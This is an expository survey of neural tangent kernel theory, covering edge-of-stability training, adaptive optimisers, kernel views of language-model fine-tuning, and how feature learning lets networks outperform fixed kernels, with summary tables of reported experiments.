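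In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same two-layer network on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights, using ten optimisers, step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 1, and large batches of 4,096 images. They compared optimisers by their effective step size, which for standard momentum is η/(1 − β). Up to the edge of stability, the curves of sharpness and loss were almost identical for all ten. The optimiser affected only the level at which the sharpness stopped rising. This suggests that the rise comes from the network and the data. Consistent with this, the curve had a different shape for a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

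Lee and Lee also found that sharpening doesn't always occur. At low effective step sizes, the sharpness ended below its starting value. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, so a run with a tiny step size covered only the beginning of the path, where the sharpness often dips before it rises. At very large step sizes, the limit was below the initial sharpness, so the sharpness had to fall.

### Mini-batches, momentum and adaptive methods

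Full-batch gradient descent with momentum also trains at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levelled off at the momentum limits derived earlier, such as 3.8/η for standard momentum with β = 0.9. In terms of the effective step size h = η/(1 − β), this limit is 38/h, which is 19 times the limit of 2/h for plain gradient descent with step size h.

With small random batches, the sharpness of the full loss doesn't settle at a predictable value, and it stays lower when the steps are larger or the batches smaller. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, does settle at 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the feedback mechanism of Damian and colleagues to small-batch training to explain why the full-batch sharpness stays below 2/η. Momentum can then have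 the opposite of its effect in full-batch training, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) treats it as an additional restriction on the sharpness.

Frozen features are a useful comparison because their curvature cannot adapt to the step size. Lavie and colleagues study normalised gradient descent, which adapts the step size to the curvature. If there are more features than input dimensions, batch noise limits the step size for small batches, and 2/λ_max limits it for larger ones. The batch size at which the limit changes is proportional to the input dimension.

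For adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ times the Hessian, where M is again the diagonal matrix of recent gradient sizes. This eigenvalue can fall because the weights move to a flatter region or because M grows. Oscillations make the gradients larger, which increases M and so shortens the steps. The central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, includes both effects. Cohen, Damian and colleagues conclude from this flow that RMSProp moves towards regions where it can take larger steps.

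### Flatness and the error on new data

Large steps lead to flatter minima, and many studies have found that flatter minima tend to have lower error on new data. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore expected the best accuracy in the catapult phase. With a fixed number of steps, they found this in every case they tried. This comparison favours large steps, because networks trained with small steps may not have finished training.

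They also compared runs with equal values of η times the number of steps, lowering the step size to the same final value in each. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 was still most accurate when the initial step size was above 2/λ_0. A convolutional network was about equally accurate at all step sizes up to the maximum, and its curvature did not correlate with its accuracy. In one experiment by Damian and colleagues, full-batch training generalised better with larger steps, but Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

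Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic objection that the same function can have very different sharpness. In the solvable model, multiplying all the output weights by 10 and dividing all the hidden weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. If ‖a‖² and ‖w‖² both initially equal m, λ rises from 2 to 100.01. At a minimum, λ is the sharpness, so the sharpness becomes about 50 times as large while the error on new data stays the same. Low sharpness therefore cannot be the direct cause of low error, although gradient descent may tend to reach flat minima that also predict well.

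With frozen features and squared loss, the Hessian is constant, so all minima are equally flat. Any benefit of a large step must therefore come from which errors remain when training stops. In networks with trained hidden layers, a large step can also change the features. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that the best accuracy usually also requires small random batches, so full-batch experiments may miss part of the effect.

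## Which practical training runs stay close to a fixed kernel?

Large steps can take a network out of the linear regime, but it can also leave when the steps are small. To check how well a fixed kernel describes an actual run, one can measure how much the empirical NTK changes, how closely the linearised network reproduces the real network's predictions, and how far λ_max moves.

### Measuring the change

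To compare the kernel matrices K and K' from two moments of training, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use the distance

1 − tr(KK') / √(tr(K²) tr(K'²)).

The distance is 0 if the two matrices are proportional and 1 if they respond to entirely different patterns of error. It ignores scale, so a kernel that doubles during training has moved a distance of 0, although its step-size limit has halved. It also weights the largest eigenvalues most heavily. In the 1,000-point example, with one eigenvalue of 159.5 and 999 of 0.34, doubling all the small ones makes almost every pattern train twice as fast, but the distance is only 0.002.

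It therefore helps to track λ_max separately. In the VGG network of Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness rose about 350-fold under gradient flow, which alone rules out a fixed kernel. Tracking the ratio rᵀKr/‖r‖² also helps, because it measures how fast the current error is falling.

The linearised network's predictions can be calculated in two ways. One inserts the trained weights θ_T into the first-order expansion, f_0(x) + ∇_θ f_0(x)·(θ_T − θ_0). The other needs more computation but is a stricter test. It trains the linearised network separately, as Lee and colleagues did, so small differences between the two networks can accumulate. The first method can give a result close to the trained network's output even when the kernel has changed a lot. In the exactly solvable model with one hidden unit, a starting output of 0 and a label of 1, the kernel grows by 41%, but the expansion at the final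 weights still gives 0.91, compared with the trained network's output of 1.

Small weight changes are much weaker evidence that a run stays close to a fixed kernel. Suppose a hidden layer computes m^(-1/2)Wφ, where W is an m × m matrix of standard normal weights and φ is a vector of m activations of size about 1. Adding m^(-1/2)uφᵀ to W, with every entry of u equal to +1 or −1, changes each weight by only about m^(-1/2). But the changes in each row add up, so every unit's input changes by about 1, which is comparable to its original size. At width 4,096, changing the weights by about 1.6% of their typical size can therefore alter the features substantially.

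In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) justify a kernel analysis of the language model LLaMA-3-8B on the grounds that its weights drifted by less than 0.011 on average during fine-tuning. Even if that figure is relative to the starting weights, it doesn't establish that the kernel stayed fixed.

### Frozen features

A linear probe is a linear model trained on the hidden activations of a pretrained network, often to find out what information they contain. Last-layer retraining uses the same procedure to adapt a network to new data. Both train only an output layer, so training them with gradient descent is exactly kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

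However, the features must be frozen in the sense that each input gives the same activations at every training step. Dropout and random image crops change these activations from step to step, and a batch-normalisation layer left in training mode makes them depend on the other inputs in the batch.

A probe may also have too few features to fit the labels. The language model RoBERTa-base has 768 activations per token, so for a probe without a bias trained on 1,000 points, at least 232 eigenvalues of K are zero.

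### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on a new task, usually in all its layers. The theorems about random starting weights don't apply, but there is still reason to expect nearly linear training. By the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, training is closer to linear when the starting residual is small, and a pretrained model may already be close to solving the task.

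*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proves that fine-tuning approaches kernel training as the width of the pretrained network goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that, in the same limit, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output goes to zero on every example of the new task.

The fixed-kernel assumption is plausible only if the new task resembles the pretraining task. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, so Malladi and colleagues appended a prompt, such as "This is" followed by a blank, to each film review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". With the usual alternative, adding a new classifier to the network, the gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression was as large as 16 percentage points on tasks where it was only 3 with a prompt.

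They tested 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, drawing five random training sets for each. The table gives the average accuracy of prompt-based fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent and of regression with the NTK at the pretrained weights:

| Task | Examples per class | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment (SST-2) | 16 | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| | 64 | 89.7% | 89.2% |
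| Sentence entailment (SNLI) | 16 | 65.7% | 57.8% |
| | 64 | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 16 | 80.3% | 56.0% |
| | 64 | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Malladi and colleagues also measured linearity and kernel change directly, because a kernel can perform well even when fine-tuning doesn't follow it. Eight tasks passed all the tests. TREC failed, possibly because its prompt was just a colon.

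The thresholds were lenient. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's average relative change per entry had to be below 2, which allows a typical entry to triple. Malladi and colleagues chose these values by hand and ask readers to look at the underlying data. The small training sets also make linear training more likely, since Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearisation grows with the amount of data.

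The learning rate also affects whether training stays close to a fixed kernel. On a news-classification task that the kernel consistently solved, fine-tuning with Adam did not stay in the linear regime. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the search for the best accuracy selected a learning rate too large for training to stay linear.

#### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. If B starts random and A starts at zero, the gradient with respect to B is initially zero, and the gradient with respect to A is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections to enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products, so the LoRA kernel is close to the kernel of full fine-tuning, up to a constant factor. Malladi and colleagues use this to explain why LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning,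 but the explanation applies only to runs that follow the kernel.

#### Training through a few tokens

Kowsher and Chen use the kernel to decide which token positions in a text need gradients. In a causal language model, each position has access only to the text before it. Under their assumptions, gradients from the last position alone can reach every set of training predictions that gradients from the full sequence can. In their experiments on such models, using gradients from 100 to 500 positions usually matched or exceeded full fine-tuning. They attribute the need for more than one position to the speed and stability of training, which depend on the sizes of the kernel's eigenvalues, not just on which are zero.

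Those eigenvalues are very uneven. At single positions in three language models, the largest one, λ_max, accounted for 19% to 67% of their sum.

### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

If fine-tuning doesn't stay linear by itself, a penalty can keep the weights close to their starting point. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² to the loss, where θ_0 holds the pretrained weights. Under gradient flow,

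d(θ − θ_0)/dt = −Jᵀr − ρ(θ − θ_0).

The residual never becomes longer than r_0, because the loss plus the penalty never rises. If G is an upper bound on the size of the Jacobian J, then

‖θ_t − θ_0‖ ≤ G‖r_0‖(1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ.

Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t. With it, the distance never exceeds G‖r_0‖/ρ.

Let H limit how fast the Jacobian changes with the weights. In terms of the loss ½‖f − y‖², the main theorem bounds the gap between the predictions of the fine-tuned and the linearised model by

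G²‖r_0‖(1 + 2H‖r_0‖/ρ)(t − (1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ).

The constants G and H have to hold only in a ball around θ_0. If ρ is at least G‖r_0‖ divided by the ball's radius, the weights never leave the ball and the bound is valid at all times. The bound is weak for long runs, though, because it grows with t however large ρ is. A direct second-order estimate is more useful. At any weights θ, the network differs from its first-order expansion by at most ½H‖θ − θ_0‖². The penalty keeps this below ½H(G‖r_0‖/ρ)², a limit that falls to a quarter when ρ doubles.

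The penalty has a cost. As in ridge regression, a strong penalty prevents the linearised model from learning patterns with small eigenvalues.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The theorem doesn't strictly apply because they used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam. In the table, "moved" is the distance of the weights from their starting point, and "gap" is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models. The penalty strengths are in the paper's units.

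| Penalty | SST-2 moved | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA moved | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |

The penalty worked as intended on the weights but did much less to improve linearity. On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the distance almost ninefold but the gap by only 39%, and weaker penalties made the gap larger than it was with no penalty. The models' predicted probabilities also remained far apart. With the strongest penalty, their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.32, about the same as the 0.33 between a prediction of 95% and one of 60%. A fixed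 kernel would therefore not have predicted the outputs of these runs accurately.

The paper also proposes using the NTK's condition number, λ_max/λ_min with a small constant added to both eigenvalues, to predict before fine-tuning how well a model will perform. The condition number, computed from only 32 training examples, tended to be higher for harder tasks. It was less useful for choosing which layers to train. On Yelp reviews, four choices of which weights to train gave condition numbers from 39 to 4,167, but accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

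### A fit of the proton's structure

Chiefa and colleagues found the fixed kernel much more accurate. Their small network represents eight functions that describe how the proton's quarks and gluons share its momentum. The predicted measurements depend linearly on these functions, so a fixed NTK again gives a closed-form solution. Because the data were synthetic, Chiefa and colleagues could compare both the network and the closed-form solution with the true functions.

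They froze the kernel at step 15,000 and applied the formula to new random starting functions. After 50, 700 and 20,000 steps, the formula had fitted about 8, 17 and 30 patterns, and its results agreed well with those of the trained networks. About 30 of the roughly 106 available patterns were enough to recover the true functions within the uncertainties. When they ran the formula for the equivalent of 10 million steps, the remaining patterns fitted mostly noise and the results got much worse.

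Freezing the kernel at the start of training worked almost as well, even though the weights in this small network moved by about 60% of their initial length. In a wide network, even a tiny weight change can make the frozen kernel useless.

The formula also separates the effects of the data and the random starting weights, which is difficult to do by training alone. At step 20,000, the starting weights accounted for about 10% of the variance of most of the functions where the data were informative. Where data were scarce, the starting weights contributed about as much as the data did.

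All this depends on the size of the starting weights. Chiefa and colleagues repeated the fits with smaller ones:

| Typical starting weight in the middle layer | Nonzero kernel eigenvalues at the start | Steps before the loss drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (standard) | 77 | No delay |
| 0.0094 | 33 | About 2,500 |
| 0.0020 | 25 | About 5,400 |
| 0.0004 | 15 | More than 10,000 |

With very small weights, the hyperbolic tangent units are almost linear, and the network can represent only a few simple functions. The loss stays nearly flat until the weights are large enough for the units' curvature to matter, and then it drops. The starting kernel accurately describes the flat part but not the drop, when new patterns enter the kernel. With the kernel from the end of training, the formula reached the true functions within 500 steps, long before the network did.

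### Training from scratch

Fort and colleagues measured the kernel throughout the training of ResNet20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs (passes through the data), then more slowly at a roughly constant speed. The slowdown also occurred with a constant learning rate, so lowering the learning rate late in training wasn't the cause.

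To test how much these changes matter, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there and continued training the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs instead of at the start cut the test error by at least a factor of three. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as normal training throughout. The comparison slightly favours the linearised networks, because they chose those networks' stopping times by test error.

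Large steps explain only part of the early departure. Even at a very low learning rate, the full network did better than its linearisation during the first few epochs, but then lost this advantage. Fort and colleagues found similar behaviour in other convolutional networks.

Lee and colleagues found that a residual network stayed close to its linearisation on CIFAR-10, which seems to conflict with these results. But their network had 1,024 channels in every layer, while a standard ResNet20 has between 16 and 64. They also chose a scaling in which a wider network changes its features less.

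### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention, which replaces each input with a weighted average of other inputs. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) studies a simplified version of attention without trained weights. If X is the matrix with one training input per row, the attention step computes XXᵀX, and a two-layer ReLU network then processes the result.

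The inner products of the original inputs form the matrix G = XXᵀ, and after the attention step the corresponding matrix is G³. If κ is the ratio of G's largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one, the same ratio for G³ is κ³. Minoza and colleagues conclude that the width must be at least of order κ⁶ n log n for the starting kernel to be close to its infinite-width limit. This gives a width above 10²⁴ for MNIST, where κ is about 1,200, and above 10²⁹ for CIFAR-10, where κ is about 8,700.

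The proof sketch uses an upper bound on the kernel's random error, so it shows that such widths are sufficient but not that they are necessary. The theorem covers only the kernel at the start of training. In the experiments, Minoza and colleagues also rescaled every transformed input to length 1, a step that the calculation with G³ leaves out.

They also measured the distance between the trained network's predictions and those of the infinite-width kernel:

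| Data | Network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Without attention | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | With attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Without attention | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

With attention, the distance grew between these widths, so there is no sign of convergence up to width 4,096. But on CIFAR-10, the network with attention was closer to its kernel than the network without it at every width shown. On MNIST, the distance for the network without attention fell by only 13%, whereas an error proportional to 1/√m would have fallen by a factor of 16. Minoza and colleagues trained with Adam and random batches, which the standard NTK doesn't describe. This may account for part of the distances. The experiments therefore support the title's claim only for the widths they cover.

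### How scaling decides whether features move

A network's scaling determines whether greater width freezes its features. In their review of training and generalisation, Lavie and colleagues describe the outcome for infinitely wide networks as a matter of how the initialisation scale, the learning rate and the width are related. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, use a formula that covers both cases. For the two-layer network it reads

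f(x) = (1/(cm)) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x),

with the step size multiplied by c²m so that the predictions change at the same speed for every c and m. If c is constant as the width m grows, this is the mean-field scaling. If c = m^(-1/2), the factor in front is m^(-1/2), which is the NTK scaling used so far. The NTK scaling thus makes c shrink to zero as the network widens.

The exactly solvable model shows what this does to the kernel. Inserting the new factor and measuring the kernel before output scaling, K = (‖a‖² + ‖w‖²)/m, gives

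K_t² = K_0² + 4c²(f_t² − f_0²).

The width appears only through c. In the earlier example, with a starting kernel of 2 and a label of 1, the final kernel is:

| Hidden units | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.0001 | 2.83 |

Maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, extends the mean-field scaling to deep networks. It sets each layer's starting weights and step sizes so that the hidden activations change by an amount independent of width. The weight update then has the form of the matrix m^(-1/2)uφᵀ above, so the activations change substantially even though each weight barely moves. The main practical purpose of μP is to let people tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

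For this to work, λ_max must follow a similar path at every width, since it limits the step size. Lauditi and colleagues find that in deep linear networks with μP, λ_max grows towards the edge of stability consistently across widths. With the NTK scaling, the largest singular values of the weight matrices depended strongly on the width, although they approached a limit in very wide networks.

Lauditi and colleagues also trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with μP. Most singular values of a hidden weight matrix kept their random starting distribution, while a few grew far beyond it. Networks of width 256 and 2,048 behaved similarly, so the wider network was no closer to a fixed kernel. On tasks with many possible outputs, such as ImageNet classification and language modelling, training changed the whole distribution of singular values.

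### Depth relative to width

Wenger and colleagues (2023), cited by Minoza and colleagues, found that NTK theory applies only to networks orders of magnitude wider than they are deep. Part of the reason is that random errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a ReLU network of width m, scaled to preserve the average size of the activations, each layer multiplies their squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. After q layers, the relative variance of the squared length is (1 + 5/m)^q − 1, which depends mainly on q/m. At width 1,000, the diagonal entries of the output-layer kernel therefore have a relative standard deviation of 23% with 10 layers and 80% with 100.

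Depth can also make the kernel change more during training. In a chain of q layers with one weight each, all starting at 1, the output is w^q and the kernel is qw^(2q−2). If training doubles the output from 1 to 2, the kernel doesn't change with one layer, doubles with two and grows 3.5-fold with ten.

### Late training with cross-entropy

Cross-entropy keeps the weights growing even after the network classifies every example correctly, so a network that was close to linear early in training can leave the linear regime later.

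The formula for K_t in the solvable model holds for any differentiable loss, because the loss affects how fast training moves along its path but not the path itself. With 100 hidden units, the NTK scaling, a starting output of 0 and logistic loss on a positive example, the output reaches 5 at a training time (step size times number of steps) of about 70, when the kernel has grown by 12%. It reaches 10 at a time of about 8,000, when the kernel has grown by 41%. With squared loss and a label of 1, the kernel would grow by only 0.5% in total.

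The drift is slow because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the output grows. With 10,000 hidden units, the output would have to reach 100 to produce the same 41% growth, which would take a time of order 10⁴³. A wide network can therefore stay close to its linearisation for any realistic training time, though it would eventually drift away.

### Adam

Adam's effective kernel, JM⁻¹Jᵀ, changes with the recent gradient sizes in M, so a linear probe trained with Adam has a changing effective kernel even though its features are frozen.

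Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam behaves approximately like sign descent, which moves every weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss. For one training example x', Malladi and colleagues show that the prediction at x then changes by −η times the sign of the loss derivative times

∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x')).

This quantity isn't symmetric. If the gradients at two inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 2), it is 4 or 3 depending on the order of the inputs, whereas the NTK is 5 either way. The size of the error also drops out, so the steps don't shrink as the prediction approaches the label. With several examples in a batch, the sign of the summed gradient isn't the sum of the signs, so the update no longer splits into one contribution per training point.

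Malladi and colleagues nevertheless found the sign-based kernels useful for short fine-tuning runs. With 16 examples per class on SST-2, Adam and a symmetric version of the sign kernel both reached 88.3%. On TREC, where the ordinary kernel had also failed, Adam reached 79.6% and the symmetric sign kernel 58.1%. For longer runs, they cite Littwin and Yang's (2023) result that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

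Adam also changes how the step size must depend on the width m. In a two-layer network with the NTK scaling, a gradient step changes the predictions by an amount that doesn't grow with m. A sign step moves every weight by the same amount η, and these moves together change the output by order η√m. To stay in the linear regime as the network widens, sign descent therefore needs a step size that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, while gradient descent can keep its step size fixed.

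## What can a network learn that its fixed kernel cannot?

A fixed kernel measures the similarity of two inputs the same way regardless of the labels. Training the hidden layers can change this measure to suit the task. The difference matters most when the target depends on only a few features of a high-dimensional input, because common kernels weight all input directions equally.

### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

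The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves the kernel value unchanged. The output-layer kernel has the same property. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that with fewer than about d^k examples, no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can predict better than the best polynomial of degree k − 1. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit, even with a penalty so small that it fits the training labels almost exactly.

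Counting dimensions shows where d^k comes from. A kernel predictor that starts at zero is a combination of the n functions k(x, x_i), so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The polynomials of degree k that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree form a space of dimension B_k, which is roughly d^k/k!. Neither the kernel nor the data distribution favours any direction, so on average the n functions cover each of these polynomials equally well. Averaged over training sets, the predictor can therefore explain at most a fraction n/B_k of the variance of any one of them, even with the best possible coefficients. In 100 dimensions:

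| Degree k | Dimension B_k | Largest explained fraction with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 100% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.2% |

The limit for cubics applies to the function x_1³ − 3x_1 on a sphere of radius √d, even though the function depends on only one of the 100 coordinates.

The number of hidden units imposes a similar limit when data are unlimited. With between d^k and d^(k+1) units, random features can fit only polynomials up to degree k. Linearising the hidden layer raises this to degree k + 1, but that model has d trained weights per unit instead of one, so the two are equally powerful for the same number of trained weights.

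In simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues found the same failure. Random features did no better than a constant on a quadratic target, and the linearised hidden layer did no better than a constant on a cubic one. When they drew the hidden weights along the coordinate axes and again trained only the output layer, the error on the cubic target fell well below that of a constant, so the failure came from the choice of frozen features rather than from freezing them.

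The theorem doesn't cover convolutional NTKs, which depend on how the pixels are arranged and so aren't rotation-invariant.

### Finding a hidden direction

Suppose that the label depends on the input only through z = β·x, where β is an unknown vector of length 1:

y = z + (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Each input has 100 entries, each with variance 1. The linear and cubic parts each contribute half of the label's variance. By the count above, a rotation-invariant kernel with 10,000 examples leaves at least 47% of the variance unexplained, because it can fit very little of the cubic part.

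A network can estimate β first. At the start of training, gradient descent pushes the hidden weight vectors approximately along the average of y_i x_i over the training set. For this target the average tends to β, with a random error whose squared length is about 198/n. Once the direction is known, only a curve in one variable remains to be fitted. The table shows how much variance the best such curve leaves unexplained after this single estimate of β:

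| Examples | Angle between estimate and β | Unexplained, estimated direction | Unexplained, fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55° | 81% | at least 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 24° | 29% | at least 49.7% |
| 10,000 | 8° | 3.8% | at least 47.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.5° | 0.4% | at least 20.9% |

Further gradient steps can improve the estimate. For targets of the form σ(β·x), Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a single neuron reaches an error of order (d log d)/n, under technical conditions on σ.

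The calculation relies on the linear part of the target. If the target has no linear part, the average of y_i x_i tends to zero, and the first gradient contains almost no information about β. Training may then take many steps to align the weights with β. So a network may not learn a target quickly even if the target depends on only one direction.

### One gradient step on the hidden layer

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) calculate how much the first gradient step improves the kernel. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and each label is σ*(β·x) plus noise, where σ* has mean zero and a nonzero linear part. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width m grow in proportion. The activation function σ is smooth and averages zero on a standard normal input. The initial output weights are smaller than in the NTK scaling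 by a factor of √m, which allows the features to move.

Training has two stages. First, one full-batch gradient step changes the hidden weights while the output weights stay frozen. Ridge regression then fits the output weights on a fresh data set of the same size, so the new features don't depend on the examples used in the second stage. This independence simplifies the proof, and the setup resembles using a pretrained network on new data.

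Before the step, neither the output-layer kernel nor the NTK can beat the best linear function of the input. The same limit holds for ridge regression with any sufficiently smooth rotation-invariant kernel.

The gradient is close to a rank-one matrix. Every hidden weight vector moves along Σ_i y_i x_i, by an amount proportional to the unit's output weight. The effect depends on the step size. Ba and colleagues use a step size of η√m for the average loss, which is equivalent to η√m/n for the total loss.

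If η stays constant as the network grows, a choice that has been compared to common practice, each weight changes by much less than its starting size. The new output-layer kernel predicts better than the old one for any ratio of examples to dimensions. But if σ is odd, the new kernel provably can't beat the best linear predictor. The improvement disappears when the width is much larger than the input dimension.

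If η grows in proportion to √m, the hidden activations change by about as much as their starting size, as they do under maximal-update parameterisation. A unit then computes approximately σ(κz + ξ), where z = β·x, κ depends on the unit's output weight, and ξ behaves like independent noise. Averaging many units with similar κ removes the noise and leaves a function of z alone. Let τ be the smallest mean squared difference between this averaged function and σ*(z) over all κ. For bounded σ and a sufficiently large ratio n/d, the squared error is at most

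10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n),

with C a constant. If σ and σ* are both the error function erf, then κ = √3 gives an exact match, so τ = 0 and the error falls as d/n. The fixed kernels can't get below 0.040 on this target, which is 9% of its variance. The large step also beats the fixed kernels when σ and σ* are both the hyperbolic tangent.

In simulations with 512 input dimensions, the errors after a constant-η step agreed with the formulas, and the error after a large step with erf fell below the fixed-kernel limit. Ba and colleagues stress that the advantage requires σ and σ* to be well matched. Other targets would probably need more than one step, even when they depend on a single direction.

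### Kernels and networks on images

The standard comparisons on CIFAR-10, published from 2019 to 2023, compare kernels with networks of a similar design, not with the best current image classifiers. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) collects many of them. In the table below, the network results and the kernel result with pooling come from a 2020 study by Lee, Schoenholz and others. All the models used augmented data, meaning copies of the training images with random changes such as flips and crops.

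| Architecture | Kernel | Network, small learning rate, no weight penalty | Network, large learning rate and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 84.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |

With a small learning rate, the networks beat the kernel by at most 2.6 percentage points, and with pooling the kernel was slightly better. The larger learning rate and the penalty added 1.7 to 4.1 points. Both can take a network out of the linear regime, but they may also help in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that feature learning caused the whole gain. Chizat and colleagues tested the effect of feature learning more directly by making the same network train lazily, and it lost much of its accuracy.

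Among the convolutional kernels with pooling that Adlam and colleagues list, the best accuracy rose from 82.2% in 2019 to 91.2% in 2023. The 2023 result used a ten-layer architecture called Myrtle and 20 augmented versions of the training set. A finite Myrtle network had reached 96.0%, so the kernel still made more than twice as many errors.

Adlam and colleagues also trained kernels on up to five million synthetic images from a generative model of CIFAR-10. With 1.6 million of these, the Myrtle kernel reached 89.1% accuracy on the real test images, and a ResNet18 trained on the same images reached 89.0%. The quality of the synthetic images may have limited both, since the kernel did better with fewer, augmented real images. As the training set grew, the squared error of each kernel fell as a power law over four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent was larger for the convolutional kernels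 than for the fully connected one, so a better-suited fixed kernel also gains more from each additional example.

Reaching this accuracy takes a lot of computation and storage. The Myrtle kernel for the original CIFAR-10 data takes about 300 GPU hours to compute, while a simple Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute. Storing a kernel matrix for five million examples takes about 100 terabytes.

More recent experiments also cast doubt on whether NTK regression predicts the effect of changing a network's architecture. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a layer changed the network's error and that of NTK regression by different amounts. Regression with the output-layer kernel gave errors very close to those of the NTK, so including the hidden layers in the kernel made little difference.

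### Kernels taken after training

If frozen features cause the gap, a kernel with the trained features should close it. The test is to train a network, compute the empirical NTK at its final weights, and use that kernel to fit the original labels by kernel regression. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) cites five earlier studies in which this after-training kernel often matched or beat the network, including Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022). It reports the same result for a target that depended on a single direction in 10 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and a network of 64 hidden units. With a well-chosen ridge penalty, the after-training kernel had a lower error than the network in every setting.

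According to this result, much of the network's advantage comes from changes in its kernel during training. The result also fits Fort and colleagues' finding that a network can be linearised partway through training without losing accuracy.

Schwab and colleagues then trained the kernel directly. They used gradient descent to find weights whose NTK minimised the risk estimate of Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues, and fitted the labels by kernel regression with that NTK. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, learn a kernel without any network. Their kernel is

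k(x, x') = exp(−γ√((x − x')ᵀM(x − x'))),

with γ > 0 a constant. The matrix M starts as the identity, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel. After fitting the labels, they replace M with the average over the training points of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, where the gradient is taken with respect to the input, and fit again. If f depends only on β·x, every gradient points along β. M then becomes a multiple of ββᵀ, and the kernel no longer depends on the other directions.

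The table gives the average accuracy of these methods on 121 tabular data sets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network | 79.37% |
| Fixed NTK | 82.70% |
| Fixed Laplace kernel | 83.76% |
| NTK after training | 85.13% |
| Laplace kernel with learned M | 85.37% |
| NTK trained on the risk estimate | 85.45% |

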